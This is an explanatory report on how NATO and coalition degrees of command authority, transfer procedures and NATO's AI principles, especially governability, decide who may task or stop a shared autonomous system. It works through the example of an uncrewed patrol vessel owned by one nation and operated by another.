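# Who can task and who can switch off autonomous systems in NATO and coalition operations

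## What a nation hands over when it puts forces under a NATO commander

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) operates mainly with forces that its members lend. A member that lends a ship or a battalion gives a NATO commander part of its authority over that force and keeps the rest. The same applies to an autonomous system, which is a machine, armed or unarmed, that carries out a task for some period without an operator directing each action.

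An uncrewed patrol vessel may belong to one nation (the owning nation), be steered from a control station ashore by a crew from a second (the operating nation), and work for a NATO commander. If it leaves its patrol area and heads into a shipping lane, both nations and the commander have some claim to the authority to order it to stop. How far each claim extends depends on what the two nations agreed before the vessel sailed.

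The question concerns only one of two powers, the power to task a system and the power to stop it. Tasking means giving a system or its unit a mission, or changing its current one. A stop order ends or suspends what the system is doing, and can range from holding fire to shutting down. There is seldom a reason to ask who holds which power over a crewed warship, because its captain receives both kinds of order and can carry them out, but an uncrewed vessel has no captain aboard to do this.

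### From the North Atlantic Council to the ship

The North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat, holds political authority over NATO's operations. The Military Committee, NATO's senior military body, advises the Council. Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) answers to that committee and commands all NATO operations, as NATO's *Allied Command Operations (ACO)* sets out. SACEUR also decides who commands whom in a given operation. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022), from which the alliance's other doctrine derives, the Military Committee endorses those arrangements and the Council approves them.

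Three joint force commands come next, at Brunssum in the Netherlands, Naples in Italy and Norfolk in the United States. A joint command directs more than one service, for example ships and aircraft together. Each of the three plans and runs operations in a geographic area. *Britain takes historic command of NATO's Arctic flank* (Bye, 2026) places the Arctic, the North Atlantic and the Nordic region in Norfolk's area. The single-service commands, also called component commands, are organized by type of force instead: land at Izmir in Türkiye, maritime at Northwood in the United Kingdom and air at Ramstein in Germany. Further component headquarters, many of them supplied by nations in rotation, direct units at the tactical level. A patrol vessel in the Norwegian Sea might take its orders from a maritime component commander, who answers to Norfolk, which answers to SACEUR. It might also come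 directly under Northwood, because the single-service commands control any lent forces that have not been given to a joint command.

A NATO commander's home country gains no authority over other allies' forces through the appointment. In February 2026 the allies agreed that Europeans would lead all three joint force commands, with the United Kingdom taking Norfolk, Italy taking Naples, and Germany and Poland alternating at Brunssum, as NATO (2026) announced. General Nick Perry took over Norfolk on 24 September, the first British officer to hold the post, NATO (2026) reported. The United States keeps the post of SACEUR and the land and air commands, and gains the maritime one, according to the Washington Examiner's *NATO reshuffles top leadership spots but US retains top military post*. If a Norwegian or Danish vessel works for Norfolk, General Perry directs it as a NATO officer, not on Britain's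 behalf, with whatever authority Norway or Denmark has passed to NATO.

SACEUR's own position is more awkward because the same officer also heads US European Command, a national American headquarters responsible for much of the same territory. General Alexus G. Grynkewich, whom NATO (2026) named as SACEUR in an August notice, can therefore give orders to an American unit as its national superior and to an allied unit as its NATO commander. Two such orders may have identical wording but rest on different authority, so a crew that receives one needs to know in which capacity the general gave it.

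### Five degrees of authority

NATO grades a commander's authority over a force, and anyone drafting an arrangement for a shared system has to choose among the grades. The table covers the five that matter here, following the definitions in NATO's doctrine, and illustrates them with the example of a city lending two fire engines and their crews to a neighbouring county during a wildfire.

| Degree | What the holder may do | What it leaves out | The borrowed fire engines |
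|---|---|---|---|
| Full command | Give orders on every aspect of operations and administration | Nothing, within the national service | The city's fire chief hires, pays, disciplines and recalls the crews |
| Operational command (OPCOM) | Assign missions and tasks, deploy units, reassign forces, delegate lower degrees of authority | Administration | The county chief may send one engine to the wildfire and the other to a flood, but cannot dismiss a driver |
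| Operational control (OPCON) | Direct forces for specific missions, usually with limits of function, time or place; deploy them; assign tactical command or control | Separate use of a unit's parts; administration and logistics | The county chief may use both engines on the wildfire until Sunday, but cannot split the pair |
| Tactical command (TACOM) | Assign tasks within a mission that a higher authority has set; delegate tactical control | A new mission | The officer at the fire may send the crews to protect a farm, but not to a different emergency |
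| Tactical control (TACON) | Direct movements in detail, usually on the spot | New tasks | A marshal tells the drivers which track to take, but does not choose the farm |

For the two tactical degrees NATO lists no exclusions. The limits in the table follow from the wording of what each degree permits.

For shared systems, the notes to NATO's definition of full command matter more than the definition, because they limit full command to national services. Nations transfer only operational command or operational control, so no NATO or coalition commander has full command of the forces in an operation. NATO also warns that the word "command" implies less authority in international use than within one country. An agreement that puts a vessel "under NATO command" without naming the degree therefore leaves open its most important term, how much authority the commander has.

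In most arrangements, the main choice is between operational command and operational control. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) explains that a commander with operational command, in most cases SACEUR, can use the force anywhere in the assigned area of operations. A commander with operational control can use it only within the strategic plan that the Council approved, and must keep the unit intact unless the nation agrees otherwise. Units are kept intact for practical reasons, including supply and the way that parts of a multinational contribution depend on one another. Such dependence is strong for uncrewed vessels. If the lent unit consists of three vessels, one control station and one maintenance team, a commander with operational control has no authority to give a single vessel to another task group. A commander with operational command may lawfully do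 so, though the vessel may be useless once it is out of reach of its control station.

A NATO joint commander would normally hold at least operational control over all NATO and attached forces in the area of an operation. Nations always keep administrative control, NATO's term for authority over matters such as personnel and supply, over the forces they assign. A nation may grant a NATO commander some control over its logistics units, but this includes authority over the nation's own stocks only if the transfer document provides for it. The authority a nation keeps over a frigate covers pay, discipline and spare parts, but it may cover a good deal more for a machine whose behaviour depends on software and upkeep.

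Two weaker relationships can look like command to an outsider. An officer with coordinating authority can require several units to consult one another but cannot compel them to agree, and must refer disputes upwards. NATO also pairs commanders of equal standing as "supported" and "supporting". If the patrol vessel scouts for an amphibious landing, the landing's commander may be the supported one. That commander can request scouting and set its general direction, but the supporting commander usually has wide latitude in how to do it. When the two disagree, the superior who set up the relationship decides, so the officer who most needs the vessel to stop may only be able to request it.

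### Transfer of authority

A nation gives a NATO commander a stated degree of authority over a force through a formal act called transfer of authority. Under NATO's operations doctrine, each nation owns its military means and sets conditions on the authority it transfers, such as function, time and location.

In rough outline, SACEUR asks for forces, nations offer them, and either a NATO command or the contributing nation then certifies each force. Certification includes checking the force's training, equipment and communications and recording any national caveats, the limits a nation sets on the use of its forces. Once the Council has approved an operation plan, it issues an execution directive, SACEUR's headquarters issues an activation order, and the nation transfers the force. Nations outside NATO that join a NATO-led operation go through broadly similar steps after the Council approves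 their participation.

NATO is less clear about when the transfer happens. Under one passage in the operations doctrine, nations authorize it when their forces arrive in the area of the operation. Under another, it happens in a NATO assembly area or at the point of embarkation, and nations should act as early as feasible. Until then, each nation controls its own forces. This may matter little for a battalion that travels by rail, but an uncrewed vessel that makes its own way to the area could spend days at sea before the transfer. The agreement should settle who directs the vessel during that time.

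After the transfer, SACEUR and the commanders below delegate authority down the chain. NATO uses "transfer" for moving authority from one chain of command to another, and "delegate" for passing it to a subordinate within the same chain. The older *Allied Joint Doctrine* is looser and has nations "delegate" operational command or control to NATO. The newer usage is safer for drafters because delegation carries rules. Commanders cannot delegate more authority than they received, so if the owning nation transfers only operational control of its vessel, nobody further down the NATO chain can acquire operational command over it, however urgent the need. A commander who delegates can always change the conditions, can take the authority back in the middle of a task, and remains responsible for what subordinates do with it.

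Those rules bind commanders inside NATO's chain of command. The nation that owns a force is outside that chain and can withdraw the force because it never gave up full command. Nations also keep their own people close to the operation to protect that power. Under the British additions to NATO's joint doctrine, the Chief of the Defence Staff delegates operational command of British forces to a British joint commander, normally the Chief of Joint Operations. In a coalition, the joint commander appoints an officer to head the national contingent. Britain also keeps several points of contact inside the NATO headquarters so that its ministry and joint commander retain oversight. A British vessel under a NATO commander therefore has both a NATO superior and a British one.

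### Coalitions outside NATO

A coalition is an arrangement that nations make for one purpose, usually for a limited time, and it has no standing Council or SACEUR. The best open description of how coalitions organize command is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Multinational Operations* (2019), which guides US forces that serve alongside others. It starts from the premise, which NATO shares, that nations rarely, if ever, give up national command. Every force in a multinational operation therefore has at least two chains of command above it, one national and one multinational. The coalition commander's authority depends on negotiation and can differ from one contributor to the next. An admiral might have operational control of one nation's vessels and only tactical control of another's in the same patrol line.

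The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish three multinational command structures. In an integrated command, such as NATO, officers from the member nations staff the headquarters together under a single commander. In a lead-nation command, the members place their forces under the control of one nation, which supplies the commander and most of the staff and probably dictates the working language and procedures. Multinational Force-Iraq, the headquarters that the United States ran after 2003, worked this way. A parallel command has no single commander, and the nations align their efforts through coordination centres. The Joint Chiefs advise against it wherever there is an alternative, because it offers the least control.

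The choice of command structure determines how many people have to agree before a misbehaving vessel is stopped. A lead-nation commander with operational control can order the vessel off its mission. In a parallel structure, an officer of another nation who sees the vessel heading for the shipping lane can only send a request through a coordination centre to the right national headquarters. The lead can also rotate, as it did in Combined Task Force 151, a naval force against piracy off Somalia, which had commanders from Singapore, South Korea, Turkey and Pakistan during 2010. An agreement for such a force has to give the power to task or stop vessels to a post, since any named officer will soon be replaced.

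In practice, coalitions mix these forms. In the 1991 war against Iraq, the United States led the non-Arab contingents, Saudi Arabia led the Arab and Islamic ones, and a council linked the two. Within the American-led part, French and American commanders each received control of some of the other's troops. On 17 January France gave operational control of its Daguet Division to the American general Gary Luck, who commanded the XVIII Airborne Corps. Six days later Luck gave the division's French commander, Bernard Janvier, operational control of a US airborne brigade, along with engineers, military police and artillery. Janvier later said he had 4,200 Americans under his orders. After the division took its objective, the town of As Salman, the US units returned to American control, except for one civil affairs company that stayed with the division until the French went home. Operational control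 passed and returned unit by unit, and both governments kept national command throughout.

### The same words in American doctrine

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the US President, as commander in chief, always keeps national command authority over US forces, cannot relinquish it, and may end American participation in a multinational operation at any time. The Joint Chiefs treat full command, the term that NATO and the European Union use, as the equivalent authority for those organizations' member states. Washington can therefore end an American general's service under a French or British superior without that superior's consent.

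At the next level down, US and NATO doctrine both use the term "operational control" but define it differently. In US joint doctrine, it includes the authority to organize subordinate forces, employ them as the commander judges necessary, assign them tasks and set their objectives. The commander may normally also regroup the force. NATO's operational control does not include authority to employ parts of a unit separately, and its definition includes limits of function, time or place. The American term is therefore closer to NATO's operational command, a degree of authority that US joint doctrine does not have. Both versions of operational control exclude administration and logistics, which makes them look more alike than they are.

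| | NATO operational control | US operational control |
|---|---|---|
| Assign tasks | Yes, for specific missions | Yes |
| Regroup the force or use its parts separately | No, unless the nation agrees | Normally yes |
| Limits of function, time or place | Usual, and part of the definition | Only if someone adds them |
| Administration and logistics | No | No |

If a nation lends five uncrewed boats and one control team to a coalition under "operational control", an American commander following US doctrine could read the phrase as permission to send two of the boats elsewhere. The lending nation, following NATO doctrine, would regard that as a breach.

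The default rules on which doctrine applies do not settle every case. US commanders in a multinational command should follow the multinational doctrine that the United States has ratified, and the rest of that command's doctrine where it is consistent with US law and doctrine. That helps inside NATO, but a coalition may have no common doctrine. In the British edition of NATO's joint doctrine, national additions take precedence for British forces where terms differ. Editions also change. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated 25 March 2025, still lists *Multinational Operations* as current but links to an amended version that requires a Defense Department access card. An ally that works from the open 2019 text therefore cannot be sure it has the current wording. An easy remedy is to write the definition into the agreement, or at least to name the publication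 and edition that supply it.

### Why tasking and stopping are separate powers

NATO's definitions of its five degrees of authority don't mention stopping a force. The power to halt a force follows from the power to direct it, so each commander in the chain can stop the patrol vessel within the limits of their authority. A commander with operational control can end its mission, one with tactical command can cancel its current task, and one with tactical control can order it to turn away or hold its position. The owning nation can withdraw the vessel from NATO command.

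All of these are orders to people, and NATO defines full command as authority to give orders to subordinates. The people who can stop the uncrewed vessel are the crew at the control station, who in the opening example belong to the operating nation. A junior operator with no command authority may have the stop control within reach. Because full command exists only within national services, the crew answers to its own admiral, and the owning nation's admiral has no command over it. Unless the two governments have arranged otherwise, the vessel's owner has to send a stop order through the foreign government or the NATO commander.

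The power to stop a system can also be shared more widely than the power to task it. Only one party at a time should hold the power to task, since a vessel cannot patrol in the north and escort a convoy in the south at once. Unity of command, the principle that a single commander directs all the forces in an operation, exists to prevent such conflicts. Stop orders do not conflict with one another, so the owning nation, the operating nation and the NATO commander could each hold the power to stop the vessel. However, any one of them could then end a mission on which the others depend, and a vessel that stops dead in a shipping lane may be more dangerous than one that keeps moving.

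## What NATO's AI principles say about control and deactivation

NATO's policy on artificial intelligence (AI) covers switching off a machine, although its definitions of command do not mention stopping a force. In October 2021 the allies' defence ministers endorsed NATO's first AI strategy, which contains six Principles of Responsible Use. One of them, governability, calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. NATO added a plan for autonomous systems and a review board in October 2022, and revised the strategy in July 2024.

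The public can read only summaries of these documents. When the revised strategy appeared, Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that NATO had not released the full text and that the official summary gave few details. The full documents may cover points the summaries omit, so an officer drafting an agreement for a shared system should request the full text through national channels.

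### The six principles and their legal standing

The allies and NATO committed to applying the principles to the AI applications they develop or consider for deployment, at various stages of an application's life. The table follows the summary NATO published in 2021. The last column applies each principle to the uncrewed patrol vessel that one nation owns, another operates and a NATO commander directs.

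| Principle | What the allies committed to | On the shared vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Development and use in line with national and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law as applicable | Two nations may bring two sets of national law |
| Responsibility and accountability | Appropriate judgement and care, and clear human responsibility | People must answer for the vessel's conduct |
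| Explainability and traceability | Applications that people can adequately understand and review | Records should help to show why the vessel left its patrol area |
| Reliability | Explicit, well-defined use cases, with testing and assurance throughout | Tests on the open sea do not cover work in a harbour |
| Governability | Use according to intended functions, with the ability to step in | There must be some way to restrain the vessel |
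| Bias mitigation | Steps to minimize unintended bias in applications and data | Its software should not keep mistaking one region's fishing boats for smugglers |

Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compared NATO's AI principles with six similar sets, including the American, British and Singaporean ones, and concluded that all of them offer guidance without legal force. NATO also has no mechanism for enforcing AI standards, according to *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Two governments could still give the wording legal force between themselves by writing it into a binding agreement.

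NATO also states in the strategy that the principles do not affect or supersede existing national or international obligations and commitments. So the governability principle does not expand the authority of a commander who holds only tactical control of the vessel. Nor does it allow the owning nation to bypass an agreement that assigns the stop control to another nation.

### The governability clause, phrase by phrase

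The clause draws on earlier American texts, and the changes in its wording help explain its gaps. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon, proposed in its *AI Principles supporting document* that US military AI should allow for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of deployed systems that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The Pentagon adopted a shorter version in February 2020, which omitted the words "human or automated" and the reference to escalation. NATO's 2021 version is close to the Pentagon's.

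The Pentagon wrote its principle for a single organization. It designs and deploys the system and keeps the ability to switch it off, so someone in its chain of command makes the decision. NATO made "AI applications" the subject of its sentence and did not specify who must be able to act. In an alliance, that person might belong to the owning nation, the operating nation or a NATO headquarters.

Under NATO's clause, an application "will allow for" suitable interaction between people and the machine. It must also make it possible to notice and prevent unintended consequences, and to act against a system that misbehaves. These requirements apply to the equipment and the way it is set up. The crew of an autonomous vessel must be able to stop it, but the clause doesn't require them to do so. A crew that watches the vessel head for a shipping lane and waits to see what happens has therefore not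 obviously breached the clause.

NATO gives disengagement and deactivation only as examples, and its summary defines neither. Disengagement might mean breaking off a task or an operator taking over from the autopilot, while deactivation suggests shutting the system down. Reducing speed or sending the vessel home could also qualify. This flexibility is useful at sea, where cutting the engines may be the worst choice. But two nations can both comply and still fit stop controls that do different things, which is dangerous if a crew trained on one nation's control station takes over the other's vessel.

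The clause applies when a system "demonstrates" unintended behaviour, so the misbehaviour must have begun and someone or something must be able to detect it. NATO does not specify whose intentions count. The designer may have intended the vessel to follow any fast boat it detects, while the commander may have intended it to stay in its patrol area. The clause opens with a reference to "intended functions", which suggests the purposes for which the nations built and approved the system. The reliability principle requires explicit, well-defined use cases. If the parties attach those use cases to their agreement, they can judge the vessel against an agreed description of intended behaviour.

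The clause leaves out three things that a drafter will need:

- **Who decides.** Neither the owner, the operator nor the commander has the last word on whether behaviour is unintended.
- **Who holds the means.** A nation may be entitled to stop the vessel and have no access to the control station or the codes.
- **How fast the stop must work.** At 20 knots a vessel covers about six kilometres in ten minutes, which a request could easily spend passing through two headquarters.

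The clause also leaves open whether a system must be able to stop itself when no human can reach it. The Defense Innovation Board's wording, "human or automated," at least included the possibility of a system stopping itself.

Not every ally has a national principle of governability. Liivoja's comparison lists governability in the American and NATO sets, and a similar "ability to respond" in a political declaration that the United States sponsored in 2023, but shows no counterpart among the five British principles. Britain accepted governability as a member of NATO, but a British officer who works only from the national list will not find deactivation there as a separate principle.

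### "Clear human responsibility"

The principle of responsibility and accountability requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility" to ensure accountability. Responsibility therefore cannot rest with the software, and the word "clear" suggests that people should be able to tell, preferably in advance, who is responsible. NATO does not specify a post, rank or nation.

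On the shared vessel, at least three groups could fit the description. The NATO commander chose the mission, the operating nation's crew supervised the vessel, and the owning nation's engineers installed its latest software. Each group may be clearly responsible for its own part, but a vague mission, an inattentive operator and a software fault could together cause a wrong turn into a shipping lane. The principle does not require the parties to decide in advance how their responsibilities combine in such a case.

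It also does not require that the person responsible for a system have the power to stop it. Its stated purpose is accountability, which mostly concerns who answers for an event afterwards. A commander may have to answer for the vessel's conduct without having any means of stopping it. An agreement can prevent this by giving every post it makes responsible a stop control, or at least the authority to order a stop.

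### A system that works as designed

Suppose the owning nation lends the patrol vessel for surveillance but forbids its use in directing strikes. The vessel detects a hostile boat, follows it and sends the boat's position to every allied unit on the network, as it was designed to do. An allied aircraft prepares to attack using that position, and the owning nation wants the vessel to stop transmitting.

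On a narrow reading of the clause, the vessel has not demonstrated unintended behaviour, because it is performing its intended functions without malfunction. A broad reading would count its behaviour as unintended because its owner never intended it to help with an attack. The narrow reading fits the clause better. The broad one would let any contributing nation treat a political objection as a malfunction, and nothing in NATO's summary suggests that the allies meant to grant that power.

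The reference to unintended consequences fits the case more closely, since the owner wanted to avoid the attack. It calls for the ability to detect and avoid such consequences but again does not specify whose intentions matter, and the aircraft's commander presumably intends the attack.

The lawfulness principle may help the owning nation if its ban is part of its national law, because the allies promised to use AI in accordance with national and international law. But where several nations share a system, NATO does not specify whose national law governs its use. A ban that rests only on government policy falls outside the lawfulness principle. It remains in force, because the principles do not supersede national commitments, but none of the six principles gives the owner a way to make the vessel comply. The owner would have to ask the NATO commander or the operating nation to act, or withdraw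 the vessel.

A drafter can deal with this case by allowing a stop when the vessel breaches a restriction that a contributing nation has notified in advance, as well as when it acts outside its agreed use cases. The parties would then not need to argue about whether a correctly working machine has misbehaved.

### The autonomy plan and the 2019 guiding principles

Defence ministers endorsed NATO's Autonomy Implementation Plan in October 2022. In its summary of the plan, NATO applies all six principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems". A vessel that follows a fixed route using simple programmed rules may be autonomous without being AI-enabled, which would make it unclear whether the principles cover it. An agreement that relies on the principles should therefore state that they apply to the system whatever software it uses.

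The plan describes a future in which allies deploy interoperable "systems of systems" together and manage different levels of autonomy. It lists a shared understanding of what autonomous systems are as an outcome still to be achieved, and defers the relevant policies, standards and doctrine to "the longer term". It does not assign the power to task or stop autonomous systems.

For lethal autonomous weapons, the plan commits NATO to align with eleven guiding principles that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed in Geneva in 2019. The CCW restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. A group of government experts had affirmed ten of the principles in 2018 and added one on human-machine interaction in 2019. The principles do not cover an unarmed patrol vessel, even when they cover an armed one of the same design.

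The full text, with a commentary by Richard Moyes, appears in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles* (2019), from a British organization that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons. Three of the principles bear on control:

- Principle (b) keeps humans responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines.
- Principle (c) calls for human-machine interaction that ensures compliance with international law, in a form that may vary with the weapon and the setting.
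- Principle (d) requires accountability for developing, deploying and using such weapons, including by operating them within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

The remaining principles cover matters such as legal review of new weapons, security against hacking and theft, and the protection of peaceful technology, and none mentions deactivation. NATO's summary of the plan highlights two of the eleven principles, which state that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons and that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject. The chain of command is covered only by the general promise to align with the eleven principles.

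Principle (d) comes closest in these texts to addressing who commands an autonomous system, but its wording assumes a single chain of command. A lent vessel has both a national and a multinational chain above it. Even if both chains are responsible, an armed vessel could receive contradictory orders from them.

Moyes reads the principle as placing accountability in human organizations, so that any gap in accountability comes from how people have arranged their command and not from the technology. But he says the principle does not address the risk that an institution may authorize a system to act so freely that its commander is formally accountable for results that the commander had little real influence over. Coalitions seem especially exposed to this risk, because the nation that sets a system's freedom of action may not be the one that supplies the commander.

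The plan also refers to guidelines "to be agreed" in the CCW, but states have made little progress on them. The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without opening negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains unsettled, after Russia rejected the word "negotiate". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The 2019 principles therefore remain the text NATO promised to align with.

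### The Data and AI Review Board

NATO set up the Data and AI Review Board in October 2022 to turn the principles into practical tools. The Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use* reported that Nikos Loutas, who heads the alliance's data and AI policy, said the board existed to keep the principles from being only theoretical. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, academia, industry or civil society.

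The board has more influence over NATO's own organization than over national forces. According to the founding summary from NATO (2022), leaders of NATO's AI projects periodically assess their own adherence to the principles, and NATO's bodies must comply with a certification standard "once issued". Allies may use the board's tools if they wish. A patrol vessel that a nation buys, certifies and lends is therefore outside the compulsory part of the scheme. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid adoption of AI. It has no role in directing operations.

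The certification standard was to be the board's main product. Work began on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (updated 30 November 2026) lists the start of that work but no completed standard. NATO may have finished a version for internal use, but a drafter cannot rely on a public certificate.

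Even a finished standard might not settle much about shared control. NATO described it as a process standard, which would normally cover how a team develops and manages a system. A vessel with a well-tested stop function could meet such a standard even if there were no agreement on who may use that function.

### What the 2024 revision changed

Allied leaders endorsed the revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024. The revision kept the six principles, so the governability clause has not changed since ministers approved it in 2021. NATO's public summary gives more attention to testing, to interoperability (whether different nations' systems can work together) and to the spread of new AI such as text generators.

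The most concrete change concerns testing. In 2021 NATO suggested that national test centres "could" support its AI ambitions. In 2024 it called for the main elements of an alliance-wide system of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, using centres affiliated with the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, a NATO agency that works with start-ups. That network had grown to 182 test centres by March 2024. NATO now expects allied facilities to be able to tell whether an application can be used safely and in line with the principles.

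For a shared vessel, such a test could show whether the stop function works, how long it takes and what happens when the radio link fails. Those results would be valuable in an annex to a lending agreement, but they would not show whether the operating nation must obey a stop order from the owner.

The revised strategy also seeks growing interoperability between all AI systems in the alliance. Greater compatibility makes the question of authority more pressing, because a crew whose control station can reach another nation's vessel can in practice direct it, even without authorization.

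In the summary, NATO lists accountability in human-machine teams, where people and AI systems share a task, as an issue that merits its attention, along with shortages of training data and AI's energy consumption. The summary proposes no rule on accountability and does not assign anyone command authority over an AI system.

### Decisions of 2025 and 2026

NATO's timeline shows no new AI or autonomy strategy after July 2024. The main decisions since then concern speed and production. At The Hague in June 2025, leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan that aims to bring new technology into allied forces within 24 months, with allies committing money and accepting risk. The plan also provides for NATO standards of approval for new products. These standards could one day cover stop controls, but NATO's public description does not mention such controls. In March 2026, a NATO test range in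 Latvia began its first testing campaign for uncrewed systems.

At the next summit, allied leaders promised in *The Ankara Summit Declaration* of 8 July 2026 to invest in uncrewed systems and announced that they were "adopting powerful AI models", without mentioning responsible use or human control. They also launched NATO's Drone Edge, which will put more than 40 billion dollars into defences against drones over five years and aims to increase the number of allied drone operators fivefold by the end of 2027. With more operators, more crews may have to control another nation's drones.

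NATO still lists the six principles as part of its current approach, but the political agreement behind them has weakened. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn, reports that the United States has set aside many of the concerns underlying the AI strategy and now puts speed first. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would keep complying with the shared principles. A buyer that wants a particular stop function would now be wise to specify it in the purchase contract.

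### Why the wording is general

The best reason for such general wording is that all 32 allies have to accept it. NATO decides by consensus, so any ally could have blocked a clause that gave a foreign commander power over its drones. The principles also have to cover every AI application, and a ten-second limit for stopping a patrol vessel would make no sense for software that sorts supply requests.

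NATO treats legal questions pragmatically and expects each state to follow the rules that bind it, without requiring one common body of law, according to a passage quoted with approval in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* by Steven Hill, NATO's legal adviser until February 2020. On this view, ministers should agree on the aims and leave the detail to doctrine, which experts can revise as the technology changes. Even broad agreement is useful. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a study by CSET at Georgetown University, argues that common policy makes it easier to align doctrine, procedures and legal frameworks.

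Hill also saw this weakness before NATO had an AI strategy. National strategies already used much the same vocabulary in 2020, but he doubted that governments would agree on how to apply it to a specific military system. With the shared vessel, for example, two nations can both endorse deactivation upon unintended behaviour and still disagree, while the vessel is moving, about whether its behaviour is unintended. CSIS similarly argues that each principle needs detailed guidance, which is hard to write because the allies have differing views of ethics and threats.

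General wording is justified only if someone supplies the detail later. After five years, NATO's public timeline still shows no finished certification standard. Governments that share a vessel can agree on that detail more easily than the whole alliance can, because they need only each other's consent and know which vessel the rules will cover.

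## Deciding which powers over an autonomous system to transfer

Governments that lend an autonomous system to NATO must decide which powers over the system to transfer to the commander and which to keep. They can record these decisions at several points in NATO's lending procedure, but the procedure doesn't provide a list of the powers.

A fuller version of the earlier example shows what such a list needs. Nation A owns six uncrewed surface vessels, and a crew from nation B operates them from one control station ashore. The crew uses them to monitor seabed cables in nation C's waters for a NATO maritime commander. The vessels are unarmed, carry radar and cameras, and use shared software to divide the patrol area among themselves.

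Allies already do similar work. In June, NATO launched Task Force X-Arctic, which builds on a Baltic version from January 2025 that aimed to make undersea infrastructure more secure (NATO, 2026). In September, Portugal hosted REPMUS, an exercise with 300 uncrewed systems and representatives of 36 navies (NATO, 2026).

### From the request for forces to their return

The 2011 edition of NATO's operations doctrine, which later editions have replaced, gives the fullest open account of the procedure. The Council issues a directive to activate forces, ideally when it approves the concept of the operation. SACEUR works out what forces the tasks require, tells the nations about the mission and its key dates, and receives informal offers. The nations then meet at a force generation conference, where SACEUR assembles a proposed force and discusses how the force will travel. Under the 2019 edition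 of NATO's doctrine, this cycle continues during an operation for as long as gaps remain.

NATO also seeks forces for its standing defence plans. Großwald's *Grynkewich Details US NATO Force Model Cuts* reports that, after a conference on 2 and 3 June 2026, General Grynkewich said European allies and Canada must quickly assign more crewed and uncrewed aircraft and naval vessels. The United States was reducing its own contribution.

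The best time for A to state its terms is when it offers the vessels, because NATO has not yet built a plan around them. Certification ends with a report to SACEUR, and A could ask that the report include the vessels' software version and the tasks for which A has tested them. NATO's published list of what certification covers includes neither.

NATO relies on memoranda of understanding and technical arrangements for the forces that nations keep ready for it. Under NATO's capstone doctrine, these documents cover command responsibilities, transfer of authority, training, evaluation and planning. A memorandum usually contains the general terms and a technical arrangement contains the details, so a table of powers belongs in the technical arrangement. If B were outside NATO, it would also have to sign a formal letter of agreement on its participation, finance and security.

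The transfer follows SACEUR's activation order, and each nation's transfer letter should state which powers it grants. For crewed ships, a list of names covers much of this, because the captain, crew and controls come with the ship. The US Department of Defense announced one transfer to NATO by naming four American warships and the British support ship Argus, while two Turkish ships took part under national colours. Naming an uncrewed vessel may not be enough, because the people and controls that operate it may not come with it.

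The example therefore needs two transfers, since A can transfer authority only over its vessels and B only over its crew. Suppose A grants operational command and B only operational control. The commander could assign one vessel a separate mission but could not detach some of B's operators to steer it. For any task that needs both vessels and crew, the commander in effect has the lower of the two degrees of authority. This is an inference, because NATO's definitions do not cover a unit whose people and equipment come from different nations. A could instead lend the vessels to B and let B transfer the whole group, but B could then pass on no more authority over the vessels than A had given it.

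According to the 2011 edition, NATO commanders may only plan before the transfer takes effect. The maritime commander therefore cannot order a trial of the stop control before then, so A and B must run one under national authority. For the NATO Response Force, which was then the alliance's high-readiness force, the transfer took place before deployment began. A clause that likewise set the transfer before deployment would settle who directs the six vessels on their way to the area.

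The letter should also state who directs the six vessels' voyage home and who removes NATO's mission data and access codes from them. Under the 2019 edition, tactical command ends when the task is complete or its time runs out. A nation can also put a time limit on operational control. The vessels may be a day's sail from port when that limit expires. B's crew would still be steering them, but the NATO commander would no longer have authority to direct the crew.

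### Which degree carries which power

The table shows how eight powers relate to NATO's degrees of authority. "Doctrine" means NATO's published definitions, or its 2019 explanation of them, directly support the entry. "Inference" means the entry is an interpretation of those texts that an ally could dispute.

| Power | Degree that appears to carry it | What stays national | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
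| Assign a mission | Operational command, for any purpose; operational control, within the limits of the transfer | The choice of those limits | Doctrine |
| Retask within the mission | Tactical command or higher; tactical control covers only movements | A veto, if the nation keeps one | Doctrine |
| Change the degree of autonomy | Operational control, within a range the owner has approved | The approved range | Inference; the definitions do not cover it |
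| Release weapons | No degree is enough without rules of engagement, the orders on when and how to use force | National limits on the use of force | Inference; the definitions do not mention weapons |
| Alter software or mission data | None for software; tasking authority for data that only express an order, such as a patrol boundary | Software and nationally owned data | Inference from the rules on administration and logistics |
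| Stop | Any degree, within its scope | Withdrawal from the operation | Inference for the stop order; doctrine for withdrawal |
| Recover | Tactical control, for an order to sail home | Salvage and repair, unless the transfer letter grants authority over logistics | Inference |
| Destroy | None | The decision to sink a vessel or erase its systems | Inference; the definitions do not cover it |

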